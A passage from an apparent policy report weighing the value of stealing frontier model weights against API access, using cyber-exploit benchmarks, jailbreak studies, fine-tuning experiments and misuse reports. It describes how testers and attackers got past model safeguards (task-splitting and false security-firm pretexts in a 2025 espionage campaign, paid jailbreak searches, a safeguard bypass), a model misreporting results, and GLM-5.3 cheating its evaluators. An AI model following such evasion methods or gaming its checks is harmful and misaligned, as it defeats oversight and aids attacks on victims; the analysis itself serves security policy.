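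Mythos Preview, the April model, fully succeeded on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model fully succeeded on any flaw with the same supporting software, though one did on two flaws with proprietary software. Anthropic ran the Claude tests itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

Anthropic later ran Mythos 5 on the same flaws with safeguards off, and it captured 78% of the available capabilities, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. With Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Because a flagged request normally goes to Opus 4.8, a Fable 5 customer can expect about 40%. The real figure is probably lower, since Anthropic turned off Opus 4.8's own blocks for the test.

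Four of Anthropic's tests show where the stronger model has an advantage. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test, it has to find a new flaw in fully patched open-source software and take it as far as possible towards an exploit. In the Firefox test, it starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has to produce a working exploit.

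| Task, with safeguards off | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a described flaw (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes the program (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Use a flaw to write to memory (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Share of exploit capabilities captured (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Build a working exploit (Firefox 147) | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The gap is about 6 percentage points for reproducing a flaw and about 80 for finishing a Firefox exploit. The tests use different scales, and CyberGym may be too easy to separate strong models. Still, the results suggest that defenders with Opus 4.8 could find many of the flaws that a thief with Mythos 5 would find. The thief's main advantage would be turning those flaws into attacks, including ones that defenders have found but not yet fixed everywhere.

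ExploitGym, a broader test, had a similar result. It covers 898 patched flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. With two hours per flaw and some of the usual protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

### Exploits from published fixes

The access argument also requires fixes to reach users before a thief can exploit the flaws. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how fast Anthropic's models can work backwards from a published fix. For each of 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, they gave the models the changed code, the severity rating, and the engine's versions from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and didn't see the private bug reports.

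Each model first had to write a file that crashed only the unfixed version. It had three attempts, each limited to three million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes, and Opus 4.8 succeeded on 11. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the test 50 times per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on one.

Each model then had three more attempts, with the same budget, to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret file ordinary JavaScript can't access. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Some public models also succeeded with their safeguards off. Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

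The fixes in the study appeared in Firefox's public code a median of 19 days before the update was available. Firefox is one of the better cases, because it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. A thief with a copy of Mythos Preview could have had a working exploit for weeks before careful users could protect themselves.

Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. Xiao and colleagues used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 18 of them. It built full chains of steps for eight, each taking an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The chains cost $15,700 in API credits, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes but completed no chain.

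Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those and built a full exploit chain for one rated unlikely. An organisation that saves time by postponing patches for low-rated flaws would be relying on ratings that assume a human attacker.

On these tests, removing the safeguards from Opus 4.8 would have gained an attacker at most two exploits. Most of the gain from stealing Mythos Preview would have come from having a better model than the public could use. But the day after Xiao and colleagues published, Anthropic released Fable 5, and anyone could buy access to a model at least as strong as Mythos Preview. Only the safeguards then kept the public from using its skill at writing exploits.

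### Refusals by the service and by the model

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that its safeguards work, so tests by outsiders are a useful check. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares models on Cybench, a set of practice hacking puzzles. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its attempts and solved the rest.

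But the older GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the same puzzles, at $1.16 per solution. For tasks of this difficulty, an attacker could use that public model instead of stealing Fable 5 or getting past its safeguards. The safeguards withhold something useful only on tasks that are too hard for the other models an attacker could use.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) recorded 5,614 refusals for closed models. Of these, 5,586 (99.5%) came from the provider's filters or a switch to another model, while the main model itself refused only 28 times. This suggests that someone who stole the main model's weights would avoid nearly all of these refusals.

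However, the 99.5% figure overstates the effect of theft, because when a filter blocks a request first, the model has no chance to refuse it. With GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came immediately. Astra refused most of the prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which suggests that it would have refused some of those requests without a filter. The best way to find out what a copy without filters would do is to run the model with them off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

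Filters can also act late. Opus 4.8 used an average of 246,873 tokens before a filter stopped it, enough to do substantial work. A customer could get useful partial results this way, which slightly reduces what an attacker would gain by stealing the weights.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, compared Claude Opus 4.7, which has safeguards, with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete its cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks.

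The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards because it involves two different models, but it does show that an attacker whose requests Opus 4.7 refuses can use another model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6. In the Firefox study, Opus 4.6 built one exploit and Mythos Preview built eight, so in mid-2026 a freely downloadable model was still a poor replacement for stolen Mythos weights.

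### When testers try to get past the safeguards

A persistent attacker can get much more out of Opus 4.7 than SaferAI's result suggests, because SaferAI's benchmark sends plain requests and so measures what a careless user would run into. Anthropic built an automated attacker to coax models into completing short offensive tasks, most of them simple. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

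Fable 5's safeguards are stronger, though skilled people have made progress against them too. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. By the time of release, they had not reliably gotten it to complete a long task, but they were still trying.

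Other attempts achieved less. A public contest that rewarded successful jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, and only two attempts unlocked a single task. The contestants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks as heavily as a real attacker might. A hired company, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the final safeguards and then got a similarly protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw.

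Protection varies widely between companies. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker with its tools to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber or biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost under $300 for both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok on cyber requests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

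FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed an attacker who makes little effort, so an expert might do better. Even $14,000 is not much money to a group able to steal from a well-guarded AI company. But a jailbreak may fail halfway through a long task, and the developer may notice it and fix the weakness for everyone. These risks should deter such a group from using the API.

In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models temporarily. The bypass led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the bypass was real but disputes its importance. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model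 it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that wasn't already available. Anthropic was judging a weakness in its own product, but it used the right standard, which is also the test for the marginal value of theft. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, a fix it could not have applied to a stolen copy. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

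Stealing a model's weights gains a thief less when the model's safeguards are weaker. On the Firefox 147 test, Mythos 5 scored about 80 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8. If a jailbreak of Fable 5 recovered half of that difference, stealing the weights would add about 40 points. If it recovered the whole difference, theft would add nothing on this test, although the thief would still have a copy that nobody could monitor or switch off.

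Guarding the weights therefore protects a company less if its API is easily jailbroken, since attackers can get much of the same help through the API. Better safeguards make the weights more attractive to steal. A thief would gain a lot from the weights of Fable 5, whose blocks seem to hold for most long tasks. The gain from stealing Grok 4.5's weights would be much smaller on requests like those in FAR.AI's test. Those requests may not represent a long attack, however, and the UK institute found that getting Fable 5 to finish a long task was much harder than getting it to answer a question.

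### From the test bench to a real attack

An exploit is only one part of an attack. The tests of Firefox's JavaScript engine left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attacker who has taken over the engine. Someone attacking a real user would need to get past the sandbox too. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering exploits and staying hidden also take time and resources.

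The UK institute's simulated networks cover more of these steps. Mythos 5 took over one simulated company network, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, no model completed the attack, but the best runs reached step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, though Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts.

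Even these networks were easier to attack than most real ones in some respects. They were small, and nobody responded when the monitoring software detected an intruder. The institute also gave the model a starting point and a goal, so it didn't have to choose a victim. But the institute expected larger token budgets to improve the results, and a skilled human working with the model might get further than the model alone. The tests could therefore overstate or understate the damage from a theft.

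The tests also don't measure how much the gain from stealing the weights would vary between attackers. A leading state hacking agency already employs people who write exploits, so a stolen copy of Mythos 5 would mostly help it work faster and at greater volume. A criminal gang without such people would gain skills it lacks, if it could steal the weights and afford to run them.

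## Training experiments on what a holder of the weights can add

Someone who steals a model's weights can train it further, so one argument for guarding weights is that a thief could turn a general-purpose model into a specialist in writing exploits. Experiments on open-weight models are a reasonable test of this, because anyone who downloads a model can train it in the same ways a thief could.

### Removing refusals and improving a skill

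Fine-tuning works much like the original training. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt or compares it with an example, and small changes to the weights make good attempts more likely. The cost depends mainly on whether the model already has the ability the trainer wants.

A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, in which case a little training is enough to make it comply. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra round of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and this kind of training could leave its scores on general tests intact.

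Teaching a model something it can't yet do is harder. The model needs practice tasks that it solves only some of the time, because there is no success to reward if it always fails, and it learns little from tasks it always solves. Training also takes thousands of attempts. Each one uses computing power, and there are too many for people to grade, so a program has to grade them.

Hacking suits this kind of training better than most skills do. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, points out that a successful attack usually produces proof that it worked, such as the contents of a secret file. A computer can check this proof instantly, whereas judging a legal argument or a business plan takes an expert.

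### Two experiments from 2025

Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had skilled engineers and millions of dollars to spend on computing. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test.

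The training barely helped. The model's score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's solutions, added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the specially trained version fell short of the company's High threshold for cyber, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

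Wallace and colleagues explain why. The original gpt-oss never refused their cyber tests, so removing refusals gained nothing there. Web browsing had helped a lot in a parallel experiment on biology, but the version trained for hacking didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security: it misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools and gave up too early on promising ideas. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on these general skills.

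Wei and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a much smaller open-weight model, on 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students. It solved 58% of them at the first attempt. With eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36, they raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80% of the puzzles.

Most of that gain came from methods that leave the weights unchanged. In the most effective one, the model reviewed a failed attempt, rewrote its own instructions and tried again. Allowing more attempts also helped a lot, so the 40% figure is partly a comparison of one try with several. An API customer could use the same methods unless the developer's safeguards blocked them.

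Only one of the five methods that Wei and colleagues tried required access to the weights. For that one, they trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at a separate set of practice puzzles. After five passes through this data, the model did better on puzzles it had never seen. Ten passes made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying repeatedly.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Wei and colleagues used a weak model and easy puzzles, which left plenty of room for improvement. Wallace and colleagues started with gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained heavily, and tested it on puzzles it failed mostly for lack of persistence and good judgement. Training on a few hundred more puzzles didn't improve either. A frontier model is more like gpt-oss because its developer has already made the easy gains, so a thief shouldn't expect to improve it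 by 40% for $36.

But the OpenAI result probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little practice material, with no examples of real zero-days, and gave the model only basic tools. OpenAI also wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had a reason to prefer a low estimate of the danger.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a downloaded copy of a program can fail that many times without anyone seeing. On a live network, where a few wrong passwords can lock an account, hundreds of failures would probably expose the attacker. Wei and colleagues therefore treat improvements made before an attack as a separate danger, and having the weights matters most for those improvements.

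### How Z.ai made GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, shows what further training can do on a much larger scale. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. Its scores on three cyber tests rose sharply.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5, as Z.ai labels it |
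|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 80 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 |

Z.ai labels the last column as Fable 5 with fallback to another model, but the first two scores in it match Anthropic's for Mythos 5 with safeguards off, so the column is best read as Mythos 5's performance.

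On that reading, further training closed more than half of GLM-5.2's gap to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and exactly half on the two-hour version of ExploitGym. The gain on CyberGym was smaller, partly because GLM-5.2 was already near the top. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, an earlier pair of Z.ai models that share a base, had more room to improve. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of that release by the technology company noze, gives their scores on CyberGym's public leaderboard as 43.2% and 68.7%. Both were run in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a change in the surrounding software is unlikely to explain the difference.

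However, what an attacker gives a model to work with can matter as much as training. CyberGym tested OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 with the same software throughout and varied only how much the model was told about each flaw. According to noze, GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most. An attacker who already knows a lot about a target can therefore get some of the benefit of a better model without training anything.

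Z.ai's method included everything that skill training needs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the same approach as for GLM-5.2 but with many more practice environments, which are simulated workspaces where a model carries out a task. Z.ai's staff couldn't build enough environments, so AI agents built many of them, along with the scoring for some tasks. A separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable and then marked the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

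Some of this practice was in hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai says the model's cyber skills still grew faster than it expected, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company had aimed to improve the model's discovery of flaws, not to double its ExploitBench score. The model also improved at ordinary programming, going from 46.2% to 66.9% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test with a six-hour limit. The long tasks probably taught it some of the persistence that gpt-oss lacked, so the hacking practice probably doesn't fully explain the exploits.

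The scores need some caution because Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's tests itself. It also set ExploitGym's time limits using an assumed speed for each model. Those speeds were 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much in two hours. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3's 54.4% doesn't mean that it completed 54% of the exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's test, but it fully exploited none of the 41 flaws when the British and American governments' AI institutes tested it in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. noze reports that the share of successes that used the flaw the testers had in mind ranged from 36% to 83%, depending on the model.

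Training against an automatic scorer can also teach a model to fool the scorer. Z.ai says it took steps to prevent this. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, which tests AI models, saw GLM-5.3 break its instructions in some evaluations and successfully carry out multistage attacks in others. The improvement in exploit writing is still real. Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits on its own.

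Z.ai hasn't published what the training cost, but a rough estimate is possible with invented quantities. If the model tries each of 1,000 practice tasks eight times per round, and each attempt lasts two hours at 115 tokens per second, an attempt produces about 830,000 tokens and a round produces 6.6 billion. At Z.ai's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, a round would cost about $29,000, and fifty rounds would cost nearly $1.5 million, not counting the cost of updating the weights and building the tasks. That total is the kind of budget Wallace and colleagues assumed, and about 40,000 times what Wei and colleagues spent.

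### Kimi K3.1 Pro without its attack material

Moonshot did something close to the reverse of this experiment. It gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3, much more post-training across hundreds of subjects, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model became better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material mixed into its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version whose weights it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

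It then compared that version with a similar one trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the filtered one. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push cyber capability beyond what already existed.

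The older Kimi K3 scored only 33% on this test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored 57.5 points higher, and 48 points of that gain remained after Moonshot filtered out the security material. Most of the new skill at exploitation therefore seems to have come from getting better at programming and long tasks in general. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar in biology, where gpt-oss did about as well as a comparable OpenAI model trained on roughly twice as much biological material.

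For a thief, this suggests that attack drills add something to a strong general model, but far less than the general training the developer has already paid for. The 9.5-point gap may understate the drills' value, because the unfiltered version had little room left to improve. It failed on only 9.5% of tasks, half the filtered version's 19%. Harder targets might have shown a wider gap. The test is also Moonshot's own, and three attempts with a hint make it easier than a real attack.

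The experiment also shows that data removal is a limited safeguard, because someone who has the filtered weights can train the model on the missing material, which is much cheaper than creating K3.1 Pro. Nobody has published a test of how much of the 9.5 points this would recover.

### Theft compared with the other ways to train a model

An attacker can sometimes fine-tune a model without stealing its weights, because some developers offer fine-tuning through an API. The customer supplies examples or a way to score answers, and the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights on its own servers. The developer decides which models to offer and what kinds of training to allow, and can inspect what the customer submits. Someone who wanted a model specialized in exploits would have to give the developer a collection of exploits, using an account that the developer can close.

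The Kimi result suggests that a customer could get around that inspection by training a model on harmless programming tasks, which would improve its hacking to some extent. But the developer can keep running its classifiers on the tuned model, and they would still block a request for an exploit. Unlike an API customer, an attacker who steals the weights can use the improved hacking ability without those classifiers, and can freely choose the model and training method.

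A customer can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5's blocks should keep most exploits out of the collected answers, but not the ordinary programming that seems to matter more. A thief with the weights could generate unlimited examples of both.

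Starting from an open-weight model is the more serious alternative, because it requires no theft and nobody monitors the attacker, but the attacker starts with a weaker model. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder. For example, GLM-5.3 was still 23.6 points behind Mythos 5 on ExploitBench after all of Z.ai's training. An attacker who stole the Mythos 5 weights would therefore have had a better exploit writer, without any further training, than Z.ai had made from an open model.

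This weakens the argument that theft is dangerous because of what the thief adds later. In August 2026, most of the value of stolen Mythos weights was already in them. Mythos 5 already writes exploits for its vetted users, so a thief would gain less by removing its refusals. A thief would gain more by doing this to a model like GPT-6 Astra, which refuses most of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks by itself. Cheap training to remove those refusals would unlock abilities that the stolen model already has but the thief can't easily use.

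Further training matters more as time passes, because a stolen copy falls behind as developers release better models. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows how much a capable team can add to an existing model in about two months. A thief with such a team could keep a stolen copy useful for longer. But Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months, so the thief would have to train fast just to keep up with the model that vetted defenders use.

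### State laboratories and criminal groups

Only a few thieves could do what Z.ai did. The technical report on the GLM-5 family lists well over a hundred authors, and the company already had its own training software and experience with earlier models. A state laboratory could have comparable staff and enough chips. It might also have the realistic practice material that Wallace and colleagues lacked in the gpt-oss experiment, since some hacking agencies keep a private stock of zero-days. It could train a stolen model on the software its targets use, and no outsider would see the failed attempts.

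Such a laboratory can do the same with GLM-5.3 or a model of its own, so theft mostly gives it a better base model. How much better depends on how far open models trail the stolen one at the time. If the gap is six months, stealing the weights spares the laboratory a wait of about that long, and it can then improve the stolen model with its own training.

A criminal group, by contrast, may lack expertise more than money. Wei and colleagues note that ransomware victims pay more than a billion dollars a year, so a successful gang could afford the computing in the example above. It would have more trouble finding people who can run reinforcement learning on a very large model, and building hundreds of practice tasks with reliable scoring. AI agents built many of Z.ai's environments, and a stolen model could help a gang do the same, but Z.ai's engineers still had to catch the graders' mistakes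 and the model's attempts to cheat.

A gang could easily use the cheaper methods: removing refusals, letting the model retry failed attacks on the gang's own copy of a program, and having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. Only removing refusals requires the weights, and the gang could do all three with an open-weight model. Unless it had hired people from an AI laboratory, the gang would probably gain more from running a stolen model for longer than from trying to teach it new skills.

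## Recorded misuse of APIs and what monitoring catches

A developer can't monitor a stolen copy of its model. How much that helps a thief depends on how much API misuse developers detect and what they do about it. Most of the evidence comes from developers' own misuse reports. Unlike controlled tests, these reports cover cases with real victims, but developers choose which cases to publish and benefit from showing that their monitoring works.

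### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

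The attackers built their system around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands and write programs. A human operator entered a target, and the system split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password. It gave each job to a separate instance of Claude that couldn't see the wider plan. The attackers also told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Each job looked like ordinary professional work, so Claude's refusal training didn't stop it.

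In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude mapped the target's systems, found a flaw that let outsiders send requests through the target's own server, and wrote and tested an exploit. After the operator approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and look for internal services. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work across the campaign, at times making several requests per second. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

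Anthropic noticed the group from a sustained pattern of activity, not from any single request. It gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the campaign had run before that. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

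Monitoring therefore didn't prevent the first break-ins, and closing an account doesn't remove an intruder from a network. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. A warning gives a victim the chance to find those intruders, and Anthropic knew whom to warn because the attackers had named their targets in their requests. If the group had run the same system on a stolen copy of Claude, the victims would have had to rely on their own security staff or another outsider to notice the break-ins.

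### What the logs revealed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Anthropic linked the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers used Claude to send deceptive emails, run their servers and sort through stolen data. Their AI agents also checked whether security products could detect their malware, and rewrote it until the products couldn't.

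The logs showed whom the attackers had targeted and what they had taken. The more than 20 targets included ministries, embassies and drone companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. After stealing the software for a drone's vision system, for example, the group spent several days working out its parts, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but its account doesn't mention contacting these targets directly.

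The same group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft reported on that method in July 2026, before Anthropic described the case, so a developer's logs may not be the only way to discover such a campaign.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems. One of them broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts, contacted victims, and worked with them, authorities and industry partners to limit the damage.

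These attacks moved quickly. In one, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning the attackers days later can't undo that, but a warning can still prompt the victim to replace its passwords and tell its customers.

A third case is more directly relevant to zero-days. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, had Claude search for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. Claude examined the products' code, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on laboratory copies. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also targeted about fifty organisations, including several government agencies.

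Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring, but it doesn't say whether it told the manufacturers about the flaws.

If the developer saw the group's zero-days in its logs, the attackers' search would have helped defenders, because the developer could have had the flaws fixed, including in products whose makers have never used AI to look for them. With a stolen copy of the model, the group could have kept every discovery to itself.

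Investigators without such logs can still find signs of AI use in an attacker's code. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let someone who already had a password skip the second login check. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google didn't believe that its own model, Gemini, was involved, and it didn't name another.

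Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began. Defenders can therefore catch AI-assisted attacks without seeing the requests behind them. But Google had only the exploit code, which was enough to get one flaw fixed, whereas Anthropic's logs of the Changsha group covered a whole research programme and included a list of targets and clues to the people involved.

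### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Many attackers already hide from API monitoring by using someone else's account. According to Anthropic, a stolen API key has value on the black market, provides computing power at the owner's expense, and makes the owner look responsible. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against political parties and media, mixing the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations targeted.

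Other attackers buy access or create false accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one China-linked group pooling accounts from several AI companies through a relay service, which makes it harder to tell who sent a request. Another tried a script that registers premium accounts, gets past the phone check and then cancels. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using illicitly resold access.

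Bans often don't last. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries, some at military institutions, covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days. Many of the platform's users kept reaching Claude through services with zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't store requests or answers. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators can't search the conversations later for a pattern. Users of these services therefore already have part of the privacy that a stolen copy of the model would provide.

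Still, a key can stop working at any time, and it gives access only to the models its owner may use. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period it reviewed, and all the attackers in its cyber cases used weaker models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal had already stolen several providers' API keys from an AI vendor, but every attempt to reach that model failed.

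Stealing the weights of a model on general sale adds less secrecy than it first appears, since a criminal can buy or steal some anonymity much more easily. Stealing them adds more secrecy when few people have access to the model and the developer knows who they are.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Limiting access to a few organisations doesn't guarantee that only they will use a model. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview without permission. According to Tech Brew (2026), the group told Bloomberg it had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model for about 40 selected organisations.

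Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web adds that the group apparently guessed a web address from the format Anthropic used for other models, and that it used screenshots and a live demonstration to prove to Bloomberg that it had access.

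Bloomberg reported that the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cyber security. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company had no indication that the activity went further. Nobody reported that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

But the group still had access two weeks after it got in, and Anthropic's statement suggests the company learned of the problem from the press. Classifiers that look for attacks would have flagged little, because the users weren't attacking anyone.

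Spies in the same position might also have escaped notice for a while, because their searches for flaws could have looked like a partner's authorised work. While it lasts, secret use of a vetted account offers many of the same benefits as stolen weights, but the intruder can't retrain the model, and the activity leaves records that the developer can check later, once it knows where to look.

### Copying a model through its API

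An attacker can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities through an API. The attacker sends many tasks to the stronger model, the "teacher", saves its answers, removes the bad ones, and fine-tunes a weaker "student" model on the rest. Without receiving the teacher's weights, the student learns to imitate the teacher on tasks like those it was trained on, and some of that skill carries over to other tasks.

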